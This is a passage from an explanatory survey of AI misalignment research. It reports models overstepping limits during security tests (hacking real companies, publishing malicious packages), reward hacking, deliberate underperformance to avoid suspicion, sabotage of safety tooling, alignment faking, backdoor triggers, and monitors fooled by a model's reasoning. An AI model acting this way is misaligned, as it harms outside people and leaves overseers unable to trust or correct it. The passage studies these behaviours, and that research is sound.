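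A single villainous persona taking over does not fully explain the change. Several of the features that Wang and colleagues found relate to sarcasm and satire, and different training sets produced different mixtures of bad behaviour. Models trained on insecure code talked more about control, while those trained on bad advice gave more harmful advice. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features weaken during the bad training and that turning them back up realigns the model, so part of the change may be the loss of a good character. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment is uneven across questions and that a model's activations before the bad training partly predict where it will appear. Anthropic is confident that personas are an important part of how assistants behave,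 but less sure how much of that behaviour they leave unexplained.

### Triggers that nobody planned

Emergent misalignment first looked easy to cure. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and almost all of its bad answers disappeared. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested several such cures with questions that resembled the bad training data. The misalignment came back, though at very different rates:

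| Model and training | Cue in the question | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good chat | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | The answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |
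| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes, the rest safe | A fishing trip in place of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |

Good training after the bad data therefore worked much better than good data mixed in with it. The low rate after 10,000 good chats suggests that the fix mostly holds, even if a trace of misalignment remains. The fourth row also changes the conclusion from the earlier control experiment, where a stated teaching purpose had seemed to prevent the misalignment. In GPT-4.1, that purpose had partly hidden the misalignment. In GPT-4o, the same cue produced a misalignment rate of only 0.3%.

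The persona account can explain these accidental triggers. The good chats rule out an assistant who is malicious everywhere but still allow one who is malicious only when the text looks like code. The fish recipes were a small part of a mostly harmless dataset, and the model trained on it gave bad advice about making money in the maritime industry. Real training data also mix a few bad examples with many good ones, so a developer could create such a trigger without knowing it.

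Another attempted cure is inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem called for, but it too left triggers behind. One dataset included 90 harmless questions, about 3% of the data, with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. All 90 were in a distinctive format. After this training, GPT-4.1 behaved normally outside that format, but in it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time.

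Dubiński and colleagues then repeated the training with the instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying. The persona mostly vanished without the instruction, but it returned nearly every time the instruction was given. In some of the models, it also returned often when they were told never to adopt an unexpected character.

In all these cases, the cue or something like it had appeared in the training data. Betley and colleagues describe a case where it had not, in a late-2025 paper on what they call "weird generalization". They trained a model to answer like the good Terminator from *Terminator 2*. When they told it that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it behaved like that film's evil Terminator. The fine-tuning data covered only the good character, so a check for bad behaviour would have found none. The model presumably linked 1984 to the evil character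 using what it already knew about the films.

### An objective or a set of habits

The argument about power-seeking applies only to a system that plans and gets around obstacles. A model that inserts a flaw whenever it reads "2024" may only have learned a fixed response to that trigger.

Hubinger thought it more likely that the sleeper models reasoned coherently about how to get through training, and acted on that reasoning, than that they just parroted reasoning they had seen. Hidden reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the largest models, which fits this hypothesis but doesn't prove it. In *AI sleeper agents*, Burden quotes a model reasoning that it must pretend to be aligned because it is still in training, and notes that the researchers had shown the models how to do this.

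Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) found that activations in the models' middle layers differed clearly between coding questions with the year 2024 and coding questions with the year 2023. The difference nearly disappeared for questions unrelated to code, where the models behave well in either year. The activations therefore reflect whether a model is about to misbehave, not just the year in the question. However, a habit with two conditions, the year and a request for code, would produce the same pattern. Anthropic also warns that the signal may be so clear only because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor.

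Neither line of evidence shows how a model responds to an obstacle. The sleeper model writes one program and the test ends. A better test would have a reviewer reject the flawed program and ask for another. A model that inserts flaws out of habit might submit the same flaw again, while one pursuing an objective would look for a flaw the reviewer would miss.

The evidence on personas is similarly mixed. The model that identified as Hitler talked about expanding Germany, though its fine-tuning data had left out politics, so a persona can bring goals with it. But most of these tests also consist of single answers, and Evans describes an emergently misaligned model as a mixture, which may give a helpful answer to a question and then a hostile one when asked again. A model that changed character with every reply could hardly carry out a week-long plan.

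A long task might make the triggered persona more stable, because each reply becomes part of the text from which the model infers its persona. Agents that continue from the record of an agent that has drifted often drift in the same direction, and a persona might persist in the same way. The most realistic evidence comes from a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and later tried to sabotage safety research in a real codebase. On present evidence, "a character with some goals" describes the triggered behaviour better than "an objective" or "a set of habits", but we don't know how long the character would stick to those goals.

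### Facts about the world as triggers

A backdoor fits both standard categories. Like the classifier with the altered panda, the sleeper model fails on particular inputs and does well on the rest. Like the CoinRun agent, it keeps its skills and uses them for something its developers didn't intend. It can do both because the input only selects which behaviour runs, and that behaviour can be as capable as any other. Christiano hopes to find malign failures through the trained machinery they rely on, but this is harder with a backdoor because the part that recognizes the trigger may never be active on ordinary data.

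Rare triggers are also hard to find by testing. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a developer who tries 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of finding it. If the trigger is a date or event that comes after the tests, the chance is zero unless somebody fakes it. An agent could later read the date in a calendar or learn of the event from the news, without an attacker typing anything.

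A model may acquire hidden triggers without an attacker. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that a deceptively aligned system would be a kind of backdoored model whose backdoor came from ordinary training. Its triggers, which ARC calls "defection triggers", would be inputs with clues that it was no longer in training. Such an input could include a real opportunity to take control, which would make it dangerous in Carlsmith's sense.

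Checking each input for a trigger as it arrives can be easier than checking a model's weights for a backdoor. ARC discusses an earlier result showing that, under cryptographic assumptions, someone who can inspect all of a model's weights may still be unable to tell whether it has a backdoor. ARC proves that a defender with unlimited computing power can reliably recognize a randomly chosen trigger if and only if the share of ordinary inputs on which the backdoored model differs from a clean one is small compared with 1/d. Here d measures how many examples it takes to learn models of that type. For neural networks, d is roughly the number of weights.

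The defender trains several new models on the suspect model's answers to ordinary inputs, then flags any input on which most of the new models disagree with the suspect model. A defender with realistic computing power can't always succeed, because an attacker can in theory disguise the backdoor. According to Qureshi (2026), Evans thinks tools that translate a model's activations into words may reveal that a backdoor has become active, but he is less hopeful that they can find an inactive one or identify its trigger.

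The proof applies poorly to deceptive alignment. A deceptive system's trigger would depend on the system's own reasoning about whether it was still in training, so it would not be random. New models trained from scratch might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. But *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), the paper behind ARC's post, points out that developers have an advantage over someone who downloads a poisoned model. They can examine the whole training process and all the data, which may be enough to find the trigger even if it is hidden in the weights.

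## Competent action on false beliefs

An agent can do harm without a hidden trigger or a wrong goal if it is badly mistaken about its situation. KataGo lost games because it misjudged the safety of one group of stones. In 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems while reasoning that those systems were part of an exercise, though how far the models believed this was hard to establish.

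### Four break-ins during security tests

Anthropic describes four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Each happened during a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve secret information, the flag. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look. The incidents cover seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

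Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling a fictional company's staff to install a Python package that didn't yet exist on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the target to install it. PyPI required an email address, and the email providers Mythos 5 tried required a phone number. To pay for a number, it tried payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen outside systems, probably all security vendors' scanners, installed the package. One leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the vendor's live database.

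Early in the run, Mythos 5 had noticed that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". It reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and unacceptable, then decided that the internet was probably simulated. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its stated reasons were that it didn't recognize the authorities that had issued the security certificates and that the system clock showed a date in 2026. The certificates were genuine and the date was right.

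An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when that machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model used about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) working out whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It then mistook neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets, broke into one, downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. Later it recognized a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

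Claude Opus 4.7 never made that mistake. In four runs, it failed to find the flag on its intended target and came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It noted in its reasoning that the website was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded every user's email address, read chat histories and deleted an account.

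The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times during the run. It also broke into an outside machine and read one person's private information. It never described its surroundings as simulated, though in 87% of its reasoning steps it treated what it was attacking as part of the exercise.

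### From honest mistake to biased reasoning

In its first account, in July, Anthropic covered three of the incidents, mainly blamed the test set-up, and described the models' false belief as arguably reasonable. In September, the company withdrew that diagnosis and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It instead attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, which favours conclusions that justify continuing, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

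To check whether Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly, the researchers showed each tool output from the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its steps. The gap was smaller for the research model, which counted 31% of its observations as signs of reality while deciding whether the internet was real, compared with 66% for a fresh copy.

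The researchers also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it committed to the upload, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, almost none did. When it acknowledged some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took this back in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% when challenged, without learning anything new.

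Even a sincere estimate of 5% would have been a good reason to check before publishing malware, but Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. A false belief is less of an excuse when the agent could easily have corrected it. Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake about permission. It said it had authorization in 75% of answers, but it always conceded that it had none when the researchers asked who had authorized it and whether the authorization covered a real company's live system.

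Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in these four incidents, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. The agents were therefore quite different from a deceptive system waiting for an opportunity to act, though the harm to the companies was the same.

A separate incident occurred in July 2026, during UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests that deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it, and tried a prompt injection on other AI coding assistants. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI's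 researchers could not yet tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

Meta and Google reported similar incidents. Meta's occurred during an outside company's cybersecurity test of its model Muse Spark 1.1, and Google said that one of its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside systems.

### Correcting the belief

If a false belief explains an agent's behaviour, correcting the belief should change it. Researchers can test this by returning to a point in a transcript, editing the evidence and letting the model continue many times. Anthropic did so just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, and at points in Opus 4.7's attack:

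| Model | Change to the evidence | How often the model went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system is real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host is on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company is years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner forbidding access | 23% |
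| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but barely affected what the model did. Its stated belief therefore did not control its behaviour over most of that range. The plain statement stopped the upload by the original route, but in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to do it. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, and its behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission.

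Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran a harsher version of this test on the AISI incident, using simulated tools so that nobody could be harmed. Mythos 5 continued from a summary of earlier work, to which the researchers added up to 16 facts that showed or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, when asked about the attack, the model said more often than not that it would do harm and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 facts. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

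Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said this would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

Mythos 5 stopped after reading a plain statement in Anthropic's experiment, but didn't stop after reading 16 facts in AISI's. Timing may explain some of the difference. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came after the reminder. AISI's facts were in a summary, and the model then had up to 50 turns.

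### Planting a false belief

An attacker can also supply the false belief. If someone changes an account number in a bill, or gets an assistant to store a made-up fact about its user, the agent still works for that user but acts on false information. The spies in the 2025 espionage campaign similarly told Claude that it was testing a client's defences.

Anthropic's experiments on the research model show that a single sentence inserted into its reasoning can strongly affect whether it backs away. Keeping the task and the model's skills the same throughout, the researchers returned to the point where it had recognized a real company and let it take up to ten more actions. Without any changes, it backed away in only 5.5% of runs, so its decision to stop in the original incident may have been lucky. When they replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, it never backed away. They then inserted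 a sentence into the model's reasoning. It backed away in every run after a sentence stating that the situation was real, in 14% after a neutral sentence, and in none after one stating that the internet was simulated.

Outsiders can't normally write in a model's reasoning, but an agent that works for many hours regularly writes notes it will later trust. When its transcript grows too long, it writes a summary and continues from that. Mythos 5's summaries in the AISI incident used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, so when it read them later, its guess looked like an established fact. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced those words with neutral ones before every experiment. The attacks continued, so the misleading summary was not the whole cause.

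### One action with several explanations

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a laptop. Folder A holds 20 gigabytes, including the only copy of the family photographs, and folder B holds 15 gigabytes of duplicates. The user values each gigabyte at one point and would lose 100 points if the photographs disappeared. The agent deletes A. With these invented numbers, at least three explanations fit:

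- **Wrong goal:** the agent cares only about space, so A scores 20 and B scores 15.
- **Wrong belief:** it shares the user's values but is 99% sure that the photographs have a backup, so A scores 20 − 0.01 × 100 = 19 and B scores 15.
- **Poor planning:** it has the right values and the right facts but considers only the next minute, before anyone misses the photographs, so A again scores 20 and B scores 15.

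*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can never settle the matter, no matter how much an observer sees. The paper concerns machines that try to infer what people want, but the mathematics applies to any agent. It describes an agent by a reward function R, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's errors, including its false beliefs. An observer who knows the whole policy π can predict every action in every situation, but still has to identify the agent's p and R, which satisfy p(R) = π.

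Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to π. The proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Any goal is therefore compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable account of the agent's mistakes.

One might hope to rule out such contrived planners by choosing the simplest explanation, with simplicity measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this favours the wrong explanations. Three absurd pairs fit any policy:

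- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that picks the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that picks the lowest immediate reward, with the signs of those rewards reversed

On the second account, the laptop agent wanted to do exactly what it did, and on the third, it chose each action because it hated that action. Any pair that reproduces the policy must contain roughly enough information to generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each absurd pair is the policy plus a few lines of code, so it is close to that minimum. A sensible account must also separate what the agent wants from what it gets wrong, so it will usually be longer.

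Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably distinguish a goal from its opposite either. If planner p and reward R explain the behaviour, then the reward −R and a planner that reverses the sign back explain it equally well, and the program needs only two extra minus signs. An assistant that served the wrong goal could do great damage. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a related earlier result that a machine with no assumptions about the planner can't be guaranteed to keep its loss below half of the worst possible.

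The theorem about simplicity has a loophole. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore present their results for "reasonable" languages as semi-formal. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions that don't come from the behaviour, such as that people usually aren't trying to fail. Langosco and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices also needs such assumptions.

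### Tests that add information

With a few ordinary assumptions, a developer can separate the three explanations of the laptop agent by changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | After learning that there is no backup | After being made to consider the next month |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | Deletes A | Deletes A |
| Wrong belief | Deletes B, because A now scores −80 | Deletes A |
| Poor planning | Deletes A | Deletes B |

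The first test assumes that the agent believes what the developer tells it and that the message has no other effect on it. Mythos 5 shows how both assumptions can fail. It sometimes acknowledged new evidence and then explained it away, and it can also take a plain statement about the internet as a hint that someone wants it to stop.

Its results don't fit neatly into any row of the table. Whether the targets were real made some difference to Mythos 5, since an unambiguous statement stopped the original attack. But it required far more evidence to conclude that they were real, which would have ended its task, than to conclude that they were simulated, which let it continue. Järviniemi and colleagues found that all the clearly invalid arguments they identified were for the maintainer being simulated. In 90% of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for Claude in the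 maintainer's project, though many human programmers have such files. When an agent's goal influences its beliefs in this way, a developer can't treat the two as separate and repair only one.

Retraining is a second kind of test, which Shah and colleagues already use in their definition of capability. The fewer examples of irreplaceable files needed to fix the laptop agent, the shallower its fault probably is. GPT-4o's emergent misalignment looked shallow by this measure, though some of the fixes left hidden triggers in the model.

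Anthropic's evidence on Mythos 5 comes from a larger intervention. The company had dropped a few training tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting that a task was impossible, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers dropping them a mistake. Researchers later went back to a version from the middle of training and continued training it with more tasks of this kind. Its average score for biased reasoning (from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased) fell from 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. So training can reduce the fault, but the experiment doesn't show how much training that takes, or whether it changed the model's beliefs or its drive to finish.

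Training may also have encouraged the false belief directly. Many of the tasks Claude models practise on are simulations, so "this is a simulation" was usually true in training, just as the coin was always at the end of the level in CoinRun. Anthropic suspects that its models may fall back on this conclusion whenever they are unsure.

Researchers can also look for a belief inside the network. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary language. Mythos 5 took 234 actions while explicitly calling its surroundings simulated, and for 44 of those actions the translation indicated that the surroundings were real. This suggests that the model had unstated doubts, but the translations sometimes contain fabrications, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. The theorem doesn't rule out this approach, since it concerns only what an observer can infer from behaviour.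 However, interpreting activations requires its own assumptions.

Researchers can estimate how strongly an agent is directed towards its goal by offering it a way out or putting something in its way. When Anthropic gave the research model a working command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it used the command in every run within four turns of losing its target, which suggests a fairly weak attachment to the flag. Mythos 5 was more persistent. When an automatic safeguard blocked one of its actions, it often tried a similar action by another route. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, it attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and held back in the rest mainly because of practical obstacles. Claude Mythos 5.1 attempted this in only 0.3% of runs, usually reasoning that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. But it also suspected much more often that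 it was in a test of its alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

Biased reasoning also weakens monitoring that relies on a model's reasoning. In the PyPI incident, one of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Removing the reasoning does not always help, however. The same monitor caught the research model only because that model had noticed the harm it was doing and described it in its reasoning.

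## Models that cheated in training or sought leverage in tests

Anthropic's monitor missed harmful actions in a single incident when it accepted Mythos 5's excuses. A grader that makes a similar mistake during training has a more lasting effect, because the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A breakdown in the grader can therefore teach the model a wrong goal.

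### Training as an attack on the grader

Because developers can't easily write a program that scores how helpful an answer is, they often train a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model can have blind spots, as KataGo does, and the training algorithm searches for them simply by looking for higher scores.

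Developers usually restrain the search with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then tries to maximize

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r(y) is the reward model's score for answer y, π₀ is the starting model and π is the model in training. KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

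Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that makes the reward model score it 5 points too high, and the other answers all get the same score.

| Penalty strength β | Share of answers with the trick after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 12.9% |
| 0.5 | 95.7% |

With a weak penalty, a mistake that almost nobody would have noticed dominates the model's output. A strong penalty keeps the trick rare but also limits how much the model can learn from correct scores.

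### What Gleave feared and Greenblatt doubted

Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind the Go attacks, drew a general argument from this problem in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most plans for aligning a powerful "main" system rely on "helper" systems to score or check it. If the helpers have blind spots, the main system can get a better rating by exploiting them than by doing the task. The post estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve this kind of vulnerability before AI transforms society, and a 35% chance that they never would.

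Gleave accepted that most adversarial examples look like incompetence, and did not expect an exploited system to cause a catastrophe directly. He worried mostly that a main system would exploit an aligned helper system and become misaligned as a result.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. In ordinary RLHF, people keep judging the model's latest answers. If the model finds a way to get high scores for bad answers, people see those answers and mark them down, and the developers update the reward model. The reward model only has to score the current model's typical answers correctly until the next round of human judgements. On this view, blind spots make training less sample-efficient, so it takes more human judgements to reach the same result. Greenblatt thought sample efficiency was already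 adequate and improving as models grew.

Gleave agreed with much of this but thought the extra work could be enormous. If people had to correct nearly every trick individually, the number of judgements might grow exponentially with the task's difficulty, whereas it might grow only linearly if the reward model generalized well. He expected the problem to get worse once developers wanted models to outperform people. RLHF would then have to teach new abilities instead of mainly drawing out existing ones, and the model might exploit the reward model faster than people could respond.

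Greenblatt asked Gleave whether he worried most that sample efficiency would get worse, that it would improve too slowly, or that exploiting a reward model would do some harm that sample efficiency didn't capture. Greenblatt suggested, for example, that a model might learn to lie by practising on its reward model. Gleave found all three concerns plausible but chose the third. He argued that if training ever rewarded bad behaviour, it would strengthen a part of the model "actively opposed to our interests". When developers later penalized that behaviour, training might remove that part or make it better at hiding.

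Greenblatt didn't see why a poor reward model would lead to anything dangerous. He expected such failures to be "totally benign" and to make the model somewhat less useful. He also thought they would appear early, because a system doesn't need to be clever to exploit a reward model, and that companies would have strong commercial reasons to fix them.

In a later exchange, Gleave mostly accepted that ordinary RLHF has a sample-efficiency problem. At worst, the model would switch from one trick to another, which would be useless but probably not very dangerous. He still thought Greenblatt's argument failed when an answer is too complex for people to judge, because nobody could then supply the correction. They also still disagreed about whether rewarding a model for cheating for a while changes how it behaves elsewhere, which researchers have since tested.

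### Cheating that spread

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied what else a model learns when training teaches it to exploit flaws in its reward, known as reward hacking. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew to be vulnerable. One cheat is to end the program before any tests run, so the grader records no failure.

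The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it what its goals were, about half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned, compared with under 1% for models that hadn't learned to cheat. They also asked it to help write code for a tool that would detect reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts, and its tools were on average 65% as effective as those from models that hadn't learned to cheat.

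Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but the model kept misbehaving as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar gap in the safety training of Claude 4 models.

The researchers added a line to the training prompt that framed cheating as acceptable, a form of inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its broader misalignment fell by 75–90%. The persona account of emergent misalignment would predict this, because cheating with permission is weaker evidence of a bad character than cheating without it.

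In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They changed the tests for 103 coding problems so that correct solutions would fail and models had to cheat to score. After only 24 training steps, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly all the time.

Two of their tests gave the model a chance to gain or keep power. In one, a company is about to install a system that detects misalignment from a model's activations, and the model has information it could use for blackmail to stop the installation. In the other, the model assists with trading at a firm whose board will expand the AI programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and the model can frame a colleague by inventing a violation. On average across these tests and eight scores from simulated conversations, models that had learned to cheat were clearly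 more misaligned than models that had never cheated, unless they had cheated under an inoculation prompt, in which case they scored about the same.

Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model in advance that cheating was acceptable. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Afterwards, the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended this view in debates. But when it later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four training runs with the documents, and from 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them. If the documents made no difference, the chance of those four runs having the four highest scores would be 1 in 126.

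Inoculation prompting isn't fully reliable protection either. According to Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's study and found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting on the models they tested. Dubiński and colleagues found that it can leave hidden triggers behind.

These experiments are evidence against the view that a period of rewarded cheating is always harmless, and they support Gleave's choice of the third worry. But the cheats fooled programs that ran tests, rather than learned reward models. A model that has read the internet presumably recognizes ending a program early as cheating. A string of odd phrases that a reward model happens to overrate may have no such meaning, so practising it might teach the model nothing about deception. The experiments therefore don't refute Greenblatt's position for meaningless tricks, but it looks much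 weaker for tricks that resemble lying or fraud, such as persuading a grader that unfinished work is complete.

### Working for the grader

A model can cheat without knowing that it is being graded. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on that. An agent trained on a boat-racing game hacked its reward by driving in circles to collect bonus points, never finishing the race, but it had no concept of reward. A reward-seeker, by contrast, might notice that it could cheat on a test but solve the problem honestly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch it.

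A flawless grader wouldn't rule out reward-seeking, because "do what the developers want" and "do what the grader rewards" earn the same score whenever the two agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, compare this with the ambiguity in CoinRun. They couldn't simply move the coin, so they changed what the model believed about its grader:

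1. Train one copy of the model on artificial documents in which the grader prefers one style of code, such as double quotation marks, and the developer's leadership prefers the opposite.
2. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies ordinary programming tasks that don't mention either preference.
4. Subtract the second copy's rate of using double quotation marks from the first copy's.

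A positive difference means that the model favors the grader. The two authorities' preferences need to conflict because a model told only the grader's preference might assume that its users shared it. Højmark and colleagues put the beliefs into the weights because a capable model that reads such a preference in a prompt may suspect that it is being tested.

They checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it usually identified that authority. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. That model had learned its role least thoroughly, and the model it was built from already favoured the grader.

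Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that trained only for capabilities, not safety. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, how strongly the models sided with one over the other changed comparatively little during training.

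Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task. One copy had learned that the grader wanted the task completed while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
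|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it while it held that belief would have thought training had improved it.

Training a model to cheat also made it more responsive to graders in general. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, had trained gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat by editing the files that tested its code. On a neutral question of coding style, the average difference in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, although none of the documents mentioned cheating. In Kimi K2.5, another open model trained the same way, the difference rose only from 2 to 15 points.

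Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of reward-seeking in other models. An early test version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In a sample of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned a grader, a tool that reads activations found signs that the model was aware of one in about 5% of cases.

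The evidence on how reward-seeking grows comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The released o3 had safety training that these versions lacked. The method also depends on artificial documents, and Jose and Stastny found that a model can seem to hold an implanted belief that doesn't shape its later learning in the expected way. Still, a badly implanted belief would be more likely to hide a difference between the copies than to create one that grows during training.

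vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Training may have affected Olmo differently, or the documents may not have worked on it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they had needed many attempts to get the documents right.

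### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can spread a trait that the reward never mentions, much as natural selection can. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the average level of a trait T changes in one round by

ΔT = Cov(w, T) / w̄,

where w is the reward for each attempt, w̄ is the average reward, and Cov measures how far the trait and the reward rise and fall together. In a small simulated policy, traits that went with high reward spread and traits that went with low reward declined, though the reward function was the same each time.

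A small advantage in reward can build up over a long training run. In an invented example, 10% of a model's attempts include some thought about the grader. Those attempts receive an average reward of 0.6, and the rest receive 0.5. If each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the share that includes thought about the grader rises to 11.8% after one round and 81% after twenty.

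In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a broader framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

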